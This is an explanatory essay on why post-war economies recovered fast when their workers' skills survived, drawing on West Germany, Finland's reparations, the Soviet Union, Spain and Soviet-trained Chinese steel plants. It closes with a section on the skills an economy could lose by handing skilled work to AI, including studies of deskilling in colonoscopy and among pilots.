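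The occupation authorities then gave the railways priority. They borrowed a scheme from the German wartime armaments ministry and simultaneously expanded all the industries that made railway equipment. By November 1947 West Germany had as many working locomotives as before the war, and the mines soon cleared their stocks, all before the first Marshall shipment. This recovery is better evidence of surviving skills than the freight totals, because German firms had to make the parts and repair the engines.

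### Workers, engineers and managers

About 4 million people from western Germany died in the war, yet the population there grew from 39.3 million in 1939 to 47.7 million in 1950. The labour force grew by more than 12 percent. The increase came from 7.9 million expellees (ethnic Germans who had fled or lost their homes in Eastern Europe and Germany's former eastern provinces) and 1.6 million refugees from the Soviet zone.

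The expellees were more likely than other West Germans to be of working age. They were also more willing, or more often forced, to change their work. Between 1939 and 1950, 48 percent of them switched occupation or job, compared with 34 percent of everyone else. This helped growing industries recruit but left many expellees unable to use their existing skills. Millions were stuck in the villages of Bavaria, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein because the bombed cities had nowhere to house them. Urban factories were short of labour while unemployment was high in the countryside.

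The Ruhr mines show how little a larger workforce could achieve without skills, food and good equipment. They employed 38 percent more miners in 1947 than in 1936. Output per shift was 1.6 tons in 1936 and barely more than half that ten years later. The British authorities had sent unskilled men from the countryside into mines with old and neglected machinery, and everyone was hungry.

Hunger also reduced the value of the skills that survived. Factory workers typically worked four or five days of the six-day week and spent the rest looking for food. Germany depended on imports to feed its workforce. The British and American authorities spent $1.5 billion on food for their zones in the first three years of the occupation, about as much as West Germany later received under the Marshall Plan.

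German manufacturers had earned huge profits during the war, which let them keep their skilled workers even when there was little to produce. They also had a good system for training new ones. According to Eichengreen and Ritschl, the government had extended vocational training in the 1930s from the traditional crafts to manufacturing, banking and services, and the training institutions still existed in 1945. Many managers also stayed, including some who had committed crimes. The Allies tried 24 executives of IG Farben, a chemical company that had used slave labour, and some of those convicted resumed their careers after prison.

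In Eastern Europe, by contrast, industrial districts in the Sudetenland and the former eastern provinces of Prussia lost most of their workers when the Germans left, according to a commentary on VoxEU. The Holocaust, the expulsions and the flight of the middle class left many firms without owners, managers or skilled staff. Eastern Europe then grew more slowly than the West. This movement of people clearly helped the West and hurt the East, but communist rule makes it hard to say how much of the difference in growth was due to lost skills.

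Other Western European countries had kept their workforces and rule of law, and most had less damage to repair. Eichengreen (2010), in *Lessons from the Marshall Plan*, puts their 1947 industrial output, excluding Germany, at 105 percent of its 1938 level. He regards trained workers and strong institutions as the main reason Europe could use aid so well.

### Why a country that keeps its skills can grow fast

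In *The End of the Economic Miracle*, the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy (1971) made the influential argument that every post-war "miracle" lasted only until output reached the level it would have reached without the war. In *Socialist Industrialisation or Post-War Reconstruction?*, Vonyó explains the reasoning. How much a country can produce depends in the long run on the number and skills of its workers, but in the short run it also depends on having enough machines for them to use. War destroys machines faster than it destroys skills, so each new machine goes to people who already know how to run it, which makes the machine unusually productive.

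A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

output = capital^(1/3) × skilled labour^(2/3)

Suppose a country starts with 100 units each of capital and skilled labour, and loses half its capital. Output falls from 100 to 79, but an additional machine now adds 59 percent more output than before the war, so firms have good reason to invest. Suppose instead that the country loses half its skilled labour and keeps all its capital. Output falls to 63, and an additional machine adds 37 percent less than before the war. Buying more machines would do little good, and the country would have to wait until it had trained more people.

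In Jánossy's theory, the boom ends when there are enough machines to use the skills workers already have. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as its workforce learns.

Hungarian economists attacked Jánossy's theory when it appeared. One complained that it had no mathematical derivation or statistical proof, and another insisted that long-run growth must depend on investment. The best objection came from Tamás Erdős, who argued that people learn by working with new equipment, so investment creates skills as well as using them. He later accepted that workers need suitable qualifications before they can use new techniques effectively. Both points can hold, since a mechanic can learn a great deal from a new machine if he already has the training to use it.

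West Germany does not fit the theory exactly, because its industry had lost little plant. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that capital per worker fell by 31 percent between 1944 and 1946, partly because the population grew. That would have lowered output per worker by only about 12 percent under the formula above, but output per person fell by about 70 percent. Nearly all of the collapse came from a 69 percent drop in TFP, compared with a 12 percent drop in Britain. The same workers and machines produced less than a third as much as before, mainly because coal and materials no longer reached them.

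These figures exaggerate the fall from normal conditions, since output in 1944 relied on slave labour and very long hours. But in 1950, West German productivity was still 30 to 40 percent below its 1941 level. This kind of loss is easier to reverse than the one Jánossy had in mind, because a factory that has stopped for lack of coal needs coal but does not have to be rebuilt. In both cases, though, recovery can be quick only if the people who ran the factory are still there.

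### Separating the rebound from catching up

A country could also grow fast by adopting American technology. This growth is hard to distinguish from a postwar rebound, because a country the war had made poor was also far behind the United States.

Suppose two countries each have an income of 60 in 1950, when the American level is 100. One had an income of 80 before the war, and the other has never been richer than 60. If growth depends only on catching up with America, they should grow at the same rate. If it also depends on rebounding from the war, the country that used to be richer should grow faster.

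Researchers apply this idea to many countries at once. In simplified form, they estimate

growth = a + b × income gap + c × wartime fall in output + d × share of workers in farming

The number b measures catching up and c measures the rebound. The last term accounts for growth from moving people off small farms into more productive jobs.

Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder*, tested the two explanations on 16 rich countries from 1950 to 1980 and found that both contributed substantially. Peter Temin (2002) studied 15 Western European countries and found instead that the share of workers in farming explained growth well but the wartime fall in output did not.

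Eichengreen and Ritschl repeated Temin's calculation for the 1950s but could not reproduce his result. They found that the wartime fall did matter. They also calculated that the move out of farming could have added at most 0.7 percentage points a year to West German growth, which averaged nearly 8 percent.

At first the equation left about 1.1 points of West Germany's yearly growth unexplained. Measuring the fall in output from 1941 to 1946, instead of from 1938 to 1948, reduced this to 0.6 points, and another change in how growth was measured brought it below 0.3. The new dates make sense, because comparing 1938 with 1948 misses both the wartime peak and the worst of the collapse. But with only 15 countries, changing the measure until the most unusual country fits can make a theory look better than it is.

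A later paper by Vonyó, *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), supports the rebound explanation with more data, following countries over time instead of comparing them once. He found that reconstruction explained most of the growth of the main Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and that a growing labour force also helped a great deal.

It is less clear when the rebound ended. *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* finds that West Germany grew faster in the 1950s than investment, labour and catching up can explain, but not from 1960 to 1973. This suggests the rebound had ended by about 1960, whereas Vonyó's results indicate it lasted through the 1960s.

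### De Long and Eichengreen's dissent

De Long and Eichengreen reject the idea that Europe simply rebounded from the war. They accept that countries whose output fell further during the war tended to grow faster afterwards. But once they account for each economy's openness to trade and level of investment, this relationship is no longer statistically significant, and even its direction is unclear.

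Comparing only countries with the same investment rate can miss part of a rebound. If war damage makes new machines more profitable, firms invest more and the economy grows faster, but this test removes that effect. The problem is smaller for West Germany, where the rebound came mainly from using existing factories and equipment better. That kind of recovery should still show up among countries that invested equally, unless adjusting for trade also hides it.

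De Long and Eichengreen also point out that France and West Germany grew much faster than they had before 1913. A rebound would produce the same pattern for a while, so the income level they eventually reached is a better test. Eichengreen and Ritschl extended West Germany's growth path of 1900 to 1913 and found that output per person returned to roughly that path. Thirteen years of data are a weak basis for a projection so far ahead, but the result suggests that West Germany was recovering from earlier losses.

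Eichengreen therefore gave the wartime collapse much more weight in 2008 than in 1991, at least for West Germany. His later view is more convincing for West Germany in the 1950s. The dissent is stronger for France, which had regained its pre-war industrial output by mid-1947 and kept growing fast for another 25 years.

If much of the growth was a rebound, less of it depended on American aid. Ritschl suggests the aid may have helped Europe return to its long-run growth path sooner without raising that path.

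### Losing scientists and losing buildings

German universities allow a more direct comparison of skills and facilities because they lost some of each at different times. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these events to estimate how each loss affected scientific output. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how productive a department was expected to become, so it is easier to tell whether they caused later changes in output.

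| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of human capital | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10 percent of physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing 10 percent of its human capital, but only to the 48th after losing 10 percent of its physical capital.

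The short-run loss was four times as large for people as for buildings. The long-run difference matters more here because a university with enough money could rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but many of the dismissed scientists had left the country and could no longer train their successors there.

The fourfold difference probably does not apply to factories, because research depends unusually heavily on a few exceptional people, and a spinning mill needs its machines more than a mathematician needs an office. But the study supports the main assumption of Jánossy's theory, that a country can replace buildings more easily than expertise.

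### What a country needs to use foreign methods

Skills also affect how much a country can learn from abroad. The economists Moses Abramovitz and Paul David described two conditions that allow a poorer country to catch up with a leader. Social capability is a country's ability to adopt new methods, which depends on its education, technical skills, firms and institutions. Technological congruence is how well the leader's technology suits the poorer country's markets, wages and resources.

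A country can have the technical knowledge to use a machine without the economic conditions that make it worth buying. Suppose an American machine costs $2,000 a year to own and run and does the work of one person. It saves money in the United States, where a worker costs $3,000 a year, but not in a European country where a worker costs $1,000. European engineers may fully understand the machine and still be right not to buy it. If European wages rise above $2,000, the machine becomes worth buying without any change in technical knowledge.

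Crafts explains that after the war, American technology became more cost-effective in Europe and European firms had stronger incentives to adopt it. Larger markets, investment in education and the arrival of American companies all helped. More of the important knowledge was also available in writing, so Europeans could learn some of it without visiting the United States.

These ideas help explain the mixed results of the productivity missions. British engineers had the training to use American methods, but long production runs were often poorly suited to their firms' markets. The Italian firms that gained had both the skills and a use for what their managers learned.

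### Did the missions teach anything new?

The missions mainly helped people who already knew their trades work more efficiently, since a tour of a few weeks could not teach anyone a trade such as shoemaking.

Silberman's survey seems to count against this, because many of the British factories he saw lacked basic American tools and methods. If their engineers did not know of these, the missions taught them something new. Some managers, though, may have known the methods but thought them too expensive.

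A person can be good at a trade but know little about organising it for large-scale production. That would explain why Silberman found the gap in mass production, which depends more on factory layout and the order of operations, and not in small-batch work, which depends mostly on skill with tools and materials. So the missions brought new knowledge, but the visitors needed their existing skills to make sense of it. The Hoover engineer who wanted a better motor, for example, already built motors for a living and knew what to ask for.

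## How did countries recover with little or no American aid?

Finland and the Soviet Union regained their pre-war incomes without Marshall aid, at least as early as most recipients did. Spain, also outside the plan, kept its economy largely closed until 1959. All three still drew on goods, credit or know-how from abroad, so none is an example of an industrial economy recovering using only its own resources.

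China offers a different test because the Soviet Union, which was equipping new Chinese steel plants and training their staff, suddenly pulled out in 1960. Plants that had received both machines and training kept pulling ahead for forty years, while those that had received only machines lost their advantage within about twenty.

### When incomes recovered

*The Soviet Union after 1945* (Harrison 2010) compares recoveries across Europe using income per person. The table gives Harrison's dates for ten countries, and its third column shows how far each country's income had fallen by 1945. French income that year, for example, was the lowest for half a century.

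| Country | Marshall aid | Last pre-war year with a lower income than 1945 | First post-war year with a higher income than 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Yes | 1928 | 1946 |
| Norway | Yes | 1935 | 1946 |
| Finland | No | 1937 | 1946 |
| Soviet Union | No | 1935 | 1948 |
| Belgium | Yes | 1921 | 1948 |
| Netherlands | Yes | 1869 | 1948 |
| France | Yes | 1895 | 1949 |
| Austria | Yes | about 1860 | 1950 |
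| Italy | Yes | 1904 | 1950 |
| Greece | Yes | about 1870 | 1956 |

Finland and the Soviet Union recovered early partly because their incomes had fallen less. In 1945 their incomes were still at the level of the mid to late 1930s, while those of France and the Netherlands had fallen to nineteenth-century levels. Recovery dates are also a poor test of the Marshall Plan, because Denmark and Norway had recovered before it existed, and Belgium and the Netherlands recovered in the year it began.

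The Finnish recovery date is probably too early. Pihkala (1999), in *The Political Economy of Post-War Finland, 1945-1952*, finds that total output passed its pre-war level in 1946, but output per person and household disposable income did so only in 1948. Even so, Finland recovered no later than Belgium or the Netherlands, while paying reparations to the Soviet Union.

### What Finland had to pay

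Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944. Under the armistice of September 1944 it gave up Karelia, which had provided a tenth of the country's industrial output and a quarter of its electricity capacity before the war. It also had to resettle 422,000 people from the lost areas, about 12 percent of Finland's population.

Finland needed aid as much as its neighbours did, but it stayed out of the Marshall Plan, which the Soviet Union did not want it to join. On 8 July 1947, four days before the Paris conference opened, the Soviet-led commission that supervised the armistice summoned the Finnish prime minister. It reminded him that the peace treaty still needed ratifying and that the reparations terms could become harsher.

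The armistice required Finland to deliver goods worth $300 million at 1938 prices within six years, about one and a half times its total exports in 1938. Finland wanted to pay mainly in timber and paper, which it already exported in large amounts. The Soviet Union had plenty of forests and demanded two-thirds of the total in ships, locomotives, engines, cables and other metal goods, which had made up only about 2 percent of Finnish exports before the war. When Finnish companies reported that they could make at most 200 kilometres of power cable a year, the Soviet side demanded 375. Late deliveries brought a fine of 5 percent a month.

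The Soviet Union later eased these terms, extending the deadline to eight years at the end of 1945 and halving the remaining debt in July 1948, which brought the total down to $226.5 million. Because this figure uses 1938 prices, it understates what the goods were worth. By one estimate, buying them in the United States would have cost $445 million.

In *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility*, Mitrunen (2024) estimates that Finland's war reparations averaged 4 percent of GDP a year. Pihkala's figures, based on government spending, fall from 4.5 percent in 1945-47 to 1.5 percent in 1950-52, averaging about 3 percent. On average, Finland therefore paid out a larger share of its GDP than the typical Marshall Plan country received in aid, which was about 2 percent at the time.

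### How Finland made the goods

A Finnish state agency gave each reparations order to the factory with the most relevant experience. It paid up to half the price in advance and covered the factory's costs plus a profit of at most 11 percent. Armaments works switched to civilian goods, with cannon factories making parts for locomotives and paper machines. Finland had built only 14 large ships between 1924 and 1938, but it built 581 during the reparations period. Skilled workers were scarce, so the agency and many companies set up vocational courses, and new technical colleges opened.

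Finland needed foreign supplies from the start. Germany had been feeding the country during the war, and Sweden took over in the winter of 1944-45, supplying 150,000 tons of cereals as well as sugar, salt, coal and coke. Sweden also sold Finland materials on credit for making the reparations goods. Poland supplied coal, and Britain bought all the timber Finland could deliver and sold it raw materials. The state agency helped firms obtain licences to use foreign designs.

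The United States rejected Finland's first loan request, in December 1944, because it did not want its dollars to pay for Finland's reparations to the Soviet Union. It changed its mind within a year and lent $40 million through the Export-Import Bank, and another $30 million in January 1947. Finland could spend the money on cotton, cereals, coal, steel, trucks and machinery, but not on reparations. This condition probably made little difference, since the loans freed Finland's own foreign currency for the reparations industries.

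Finland's long-term foreign loans in these years came to $126 million after repayments. Mitrunen calculates that this would have covered about 60 percent of the cost of reparations up to 1948. By Pihkala's figures, which cover slightly different periods, the share was just over half. Norway, a country of similar size and income, received $255 million under the Marshall Plan, most of which it never had to repay.

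Finland also gained from the Marshall Plan indirectly. Its recovery depended on selling timber, pulp and paper to Western Europe, and American aid helped its customers there to keep importing. Pihkala concludes that export growth and foreign loans allowed Finland to pay its reparations without hyperinflation. Finland's case therefore shows that a country could recover without its own share of the aid, but it does not show how well Finland would have recovered if its neighbours had also received none.

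### Did the reparations change Finnish industry?

Mitrunen tests whether eight years of forced production had a lasting effect. He measures each industry's exposure by dividing the value of its reparations deliveries by the number of people it employed in 1943. Shipbuilding and cable making scored high. The paper industry delivered a great deal but scored low because it was already large. Mitrunen follows 162 manufacturing industries from 1934 to 1970 and compares how fast the more and less exposed ones grew.

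The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1944 but then diverged. After the deliveries began, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another gained, on average, about 20 percent in output and 17 percent in employment relative to the other. By 1970, eighteen years after the last shipment, the gap in output had reached about 35 percent. Most of the effect came from industries that needed highly skilled workers, such as shipbuilding and machinery.

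A general boom in heavy industry is unlikely to explain the Finnish result, even though all of Europe needed ships and machines for reconstruction. Mitrunen finds that in Norway, which paid no reparations, the same industries grew no faster than others.

People who lived in the Finnish districts most involved in the work were more likely to leave farming, and they had higher incomes in the 1970s. Children and young adults there also got more education, so Finland seems to have gained skills as well as factories.

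But the comparison cannot show whether Finland as a whole ended up richer. The government gave import licences to the reparations industries first, so some of the early gap may reflect shortages in other industries. The Soviet Union also signed a five-year trade agreement in 1950 and began to buy Finnish metal goods commercially. Pihkala writes that the metal industry and shipyards came to depend on Soviet orders. Some of the lasting growth may therefore have come from having a guaranteed buyer, not only from what the factories had learned.

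Finland's circumstances also make its recovery hard to generalise from. The war had destroyed only about 2 percent of its national wealth, and its courts, civil service and companies survived intact. The country was small enough for Swedish supplies to help substantially. About 60 percent of its workers were in farming and forestry, so industry could recruit from the countryside. Finland could also export timber just as its price was rising.

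### The Soviet Union

The Second World War killed one in eight Soviet citizens and destroyed about a third of the country's wealth, yet income per person passed its 1938 level by 1948. After the First World War and the civil war that followed, the same recovery had taken seven to ten years of peace.

Harrison attributes the speed of the Soviet recovery mainly to a backlog of unused potential, an idea he takes from Jánossy. He traces the backlog to well before the German invasion of 1941. The economy had suffered from the First World War, the civil war, the forced collectivisation of farms from 1929 and Stalin's mass arrests and executions of 1937. It had not fully recovered from each before the next came.

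Output per worker grew by 3.8 percent a year between 1946 and 1961, or about 75 percent in total. Harrison puts the trend from 1913 to 1973 at only 1.3 percent a year, which would have raised output per worker by 21 percent over those fifteen years. If he is right, most of the post-war growth was catching up. But the share depends on where the trend begins. Starting in 1928 gives a trend of 2.0 percent a year, or 35 percent over fifteen years.

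The Soviet recovery is hard to reconcile with the argument that Europe needed market reforms to recover. Harrison finds that Soviet economic institutions were, if anything, more centralised, secretive and punitive in the late 1940s than in the late 1930s. A country could evidently rebound for a while under bad policies. Harrison suggests that Stalin's rule did become more efficient in one respect, because people's wartime behaviour had shown him who was disloyal and he no longer resorted to mass terror of the kind that had killed tens of thousands of managers, engineers and others. This is plausible, but Harrison does not measure how much this change added to output.

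The Soviet Union also received a great deal from abroad. During the war the United States sent it about $11 billion of supplies under Lend-Lease, its programme of aid to allies. Much of this was food and military equipment that was used up in the war, but it also included trucks, locomotives and machine tools that could still be useful afterwards.

After the war, the Soviet Union took machinery from the territory it occupied, including East Germany. In October 1946 Soviet forces also moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union, many of them to work on aircraft and rockets. In Manchuria, a region of China that Japan had occupied, Soviet troops stripped the Japanese-built factories. Giorcelli and Li report that steelmaking capacity there had fallen by 50 to 100 percent by 1946.

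The Finnish reparations were also part of this supply. They were small relative to the Soviet economy, but they provided goods it badly needed. The head of the Soviet reparations delegation said that his country had a glaring lack of cable in 1944.

Harrison does not estimate how much these transfers contributed. They are unlikely to explain most of the recovery, given the size of the Soviet economy, but they mean the recovery was not self-reliant. Soviet industry also used American methods for planning work and controlling quality, which its planners had adopted in the early 1930s as part of "scientific management."

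Few countries could have copied the Soviet recovery. The Soviet Union had its own coal, oil, iron ore and farmland, and its government could put heavy industry first even when people were starving. A famine after the harvest failure of 1946 killed about one and a half million people. The country had also been poorer than most of Western Europe before the war, so regaining its pre-war income still left it with a much lower standard of living than theirs.

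### Spain

Spain stayed neutral in the Second World War but had fought a civil war from 1936 to 1939. General Francisco Franco, who won that war with German and Italian help, was still in power when the Marshall Plan began, and the plan excluded Spain. His government sought self-sufficiency and tightly controlled imports and foreign currency, much as Perón's did in Argentina.

In 1959 Spain sharply reduced its trade barriers and reformed its exchange rate with help from the International Monetary Fund. Crafts cites an estimate that the reforms raised annual growth in income per person by almost 1 percentage point until the mid-1970s. An extra point a year for fifteen years would make income about 16 percent higher.

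Crafts attributes the delay to Spain's exclusion from the Marshall Plan. But Franco had chosen self-sufficiency years earlier and might have kept his controls even with American aid, since countries that did receive aid had resisted American demands.

Spain's economy was never completely closed. Argentina sold it wheat on credit in the late 1940s, and the United States began giving it aid in 1953 in return for military bases. Spain also had no factories to rebuild after the Second World War, and was poorer and more agricultural than Britain or France. Its rapid growth after 1959 therefore shows what a poor country could gain by opening up to richer neighbours, rather than how an advanced economy could recover alone.

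### The Soviet withdrawal from China

China's new Communist government wanted modern heavy industry but lacked the expertise to build it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help with what became known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Together they were worth 46 percent of China's 1949 GDP. China paid for most of them itself, since the Soviet Union made no grants and lent only $300 million.

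Almost half of the investment went to steel. The plan was to build 304 steel plants in 20 industrial clusters, each plant a copy of one in the Soviet Union. Each would receive modern Soviet machines, and Soviet experts would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. The training covered science, how to run the machines, planning, maintenance and quality control.

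Soviet factories could not make the equipment fast enough, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. The experts often had to learn to use the new machines themselves before they could teach anyone, and their interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the Chinese plants started work with old domestic equipment. In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped all deliveries.

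Three Chinese plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The team of experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they could start at Tangshan.

A Western specialist who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers with the same kind of furnace were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

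### What happened to the plants

Giorcelli and Li use these accidents of timing to separate the effects of machines and training. They follow all 304 plants to 2000, using annual reports that the steel industry prepared for the government. In simplified form, they estimate

log of output = the plant's usual level + the effect of the year + m × machines + k × training + an unexplained remainder

The number m measures how far plants with Soviet machines moved ahead of those without, and k measures the additional lead of plants that also received training. Giorcelli and Li estimate both separately for each year after the machines arrived or should have arrived.

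| What the plants received | Number of plants | Example | Steel output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Baotou | 7.9 percent more than plants with machines only after 2 years, 19.1 percent more after 20 and 48.7 percent more after 40 |
| Machines only | 91 | Tangshan | 12 percent more than plants with neither after 7 years, but no clear lead after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Taiyuan | Mostly flat |

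Productivity followed the same pattern, because the trained plants produced more steel with similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron. In Italy, too, the gains from training outlasted those from machines.

The training's first gains came from better routines. Soviet experts taught a way of sampling molten metal that cut the time needed to test its composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. Trained plants did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns. They also rejected less of their own steel, and customers returned less.

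Later gains came from replacing the Soviet machines, which were out of date by the late 1960s. Trained plants were much more likely to introduce newer technologies such as the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to make steel, and continuous casting, which shapes molten metal without first pouring it into separate moulds. The Soviet experts had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and the plants later opened their own schools for technicians. They could therefore train new people after the experts had left, which helps explain why their lead kept growing.

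### How far to trust the Chinese results

Giorcelli and Li find no sign that the three groups of plants differed from the start, as they might have if the Soviet Union had served the most promising ones first. In the five years before the transfers, output grew at similar rates in all three groups. The plants also had similar workforces and access to coal. Moving a delayed machine to a better plant would have been difficult in any case, because each plant was built to match a particular Soviet factory.

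Output figures from a planned economy call for some caution because managers had reasons to exaggerate. But these figures came from internal reports, and the customers who received the steel could check the quantities. Records of new technology, from a different source, support the same conclusion. A more serious limitation is that the 304 plants belonged to only 20 clusters, so the evidence is weaker than the number of plants suggests.

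The same pattern appeared outside steel. Across all the industries covered by the projects, firms that had received both machines and training produced 41.5 percent more value added in 1985, while those that had received only machines did no better than those with neither. But Giorcelli and Li cite a study by Heblich and colleagues, which found that counties with the projects suffered in the long run because they had become too specialised.

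The plants that received neither machines nor training are the closest example here of industry left on its own. They kept making steel but hardly improved for decades. Even these plants had begun as copies of Soviet factories. As state enterprises, they could survive without matching other producers' quality or costs, and many would probably have closed in a market economy.

### How close any country came to recovering alone

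China came closest to isolation. It faced a Western embargo until at least 1978, and after the break with the Soviet Union its only foreign partner was Albania, which was far poorer and received aid from China. But China was mostly building modern industry for the first time, not restoring an advanced economy. Because its income started low, simple improvements could also produce large gains.

China also had some contact with outside economies. It bought grain from Canada and Australia from 1961, after a famine that killed at least 16 million people. The basic oxygen process came from Austria, where steelmakers had used it since the early 1950s, so Chinese engineers knew it worked before they developed their own version. Most importantly, the plants that kept improving were the ones whose staff Soviet experts had already trained.

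The other countries lost or lacked one source of help but could turn to another. Finland could not accept Marshall aid, but it could buy food, coal and steel from Sweden and could still borrow from the United States. The Soviet Union could take machines from Germany because German industry had survived the war. This help was available only because other economies still had working factories and people who could run them.

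Even the Chinese plants that had received training bought from foreign suppliers once they could. After China reopened its trade in 1978, they imported 17 percent less Western machinery to replace their own than plants that had received only machines, but 20 percent more equipment to use alongside their existing machinery. Their skills had made them less dependent on foreign replacements and better able to use foreign equipment that complemented their own.

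## What could an economy lose by delegating most skilled work to AI?

An economy that delegated most of its skilled work to AI could keep its factories, hospitals and software but lose the people able to run, repair and check them. No economy is close to this yet. Experiments show that people often learn less when AI gives them the answers, but the evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is thin and disputed.

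### What delegation means and when it would matter

Economy-wide AI delegation means that most sectors rely on AI for skilled work that people once did and no longer practise. An engineer who has AI draft a bridge design but checks the loads herself is still practising. If she approves designs unread for ten years and her firm stops hiring junior engineers, the firm has delegated the work.

Losing these skills may do little harm while the AI keeps working, just as few people miss doing long division by hand. The loss would matter if the AI stopped working. A fault or an attack might disable it, its owner or a foreign government might withdraw it, or people might shut it off because they no longer trusted it.

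Shutting down an AI over lost trust is especially hard because somebody must first notice that its work has gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI but struggle to do so because it has no workable alternative. A hospital might keep letting an AI set drug doses, despite distrusting it, if nobody on its staff could still calculate them.

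### How the damage would differ from Europe's

The war left Western Europe short of food, coal and dollars and destroyed some of its factories and equipment, but most of its skills survived. Delegating most skilled work to AI would instead leave the buildings, machines and raw materials in place, but fewer people could do the work or judge whether it had been done well.

The economy could also lose the courses, apprenticeships and junior jobs through which beginners become experts. A junior accountant who prepares simple accounts may add little to a firm's output that year, but she is learning to audit complicated ones later. If AI prepares the simple accounts instead, the firm saves her salary but doesn't train her as a future auditor.

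The formula for Europe's recovery, capital^(1/3) × skilled labour^(2/3), can also separate the effect of losing the AI from the effect of losing the skills. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and 100 of skilled labour, so its output is 100. It adopts AI that does the work of 150 units of skilled labour, while people go on doing 50 units themselves and stop doing the rest. Output rises to 159. If the AI then stops working and capital is unchanged, output falls to 100 if people have kept all their old skills, but to 63 if they have kept only half.

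The formula probably understates the damage because it treats the remaining skills as evenly spread across the economy. A hospital with plenty of surgeons but no anaesthetists, for example, cannot operate. People might also be unable to run factories designed for AI to control.

How long the fall lasted would matter more than how deep it was. West Germany's collapse at the end of the war was deeper than the one in this example, but much of it could be reversed quickly. An economy that had lost its engineers would have to train new ones, which takes years even when there are people to teach them.

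### How far delegation has gone

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. A Gallup survey published in November 2026 found that 16 percent of US employees use AI at work every day, and 53 percent use it at least a few times a year.

These figures measure use of AI, which is much broader than delegation. They count a business that uses AI to tidy up its letters as well as one that has handed its accounts over to AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that records of AI use show which tasks people bring to it but not whether they could still do them alone, so nobody knows how much skilled work people have stopped practising.

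Job losses are also small so far. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies or others have attributed to AI since May 2023. That is little more than one in a thousand American workers in over three years. The losses are concentrated in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

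Hiring may matter more than layoffs for preserving skills. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but hires no beginners looks stable until those staff retire. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to continue doing little hiring or firing for another year.

### Do experienced workers lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

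*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. The margin of error for this decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The fall may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect adenoma detection. If doctors used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, for instance, the detection rate among the others would drop without any change in skill. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

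In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI (percent) | With AI (percent) | After AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
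| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. For the Polish doctors, Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The measures differ, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in the Norwegian group.

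Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for other patients when he measured their unaided work. If so, the skill came back quickly, because the experienced Norwegians' examinations after the AI period took place, on average, only about four months later than those during it. But nobody tested them without AI during that period, so their skill may never have fallen. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may not have relied on it much.

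No study of AI has yet directly measured how fast a lost skill returns. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that the remedy is simple in principle: a doctor who has lost a skill through disuse can start practising it again. Four months of using a screen that marks polyps is a weak test of that idea, because the doctor still handles the camera and looks at the bowel, and so keeps practising most of the job.

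Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a simulator study of pilots who had relied on autopilots for years. They could still handle the controls well, but 38 percent failed basic tests of keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. Automation may therefore do more harm to mental skills than to manual ones, and mental work is what AI is most likely to take over.

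### Do people learn less when AI helps?

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can assign people at random to work with or without AI. In all the main trials, one group practised with AI, and then everyone took a test without it.

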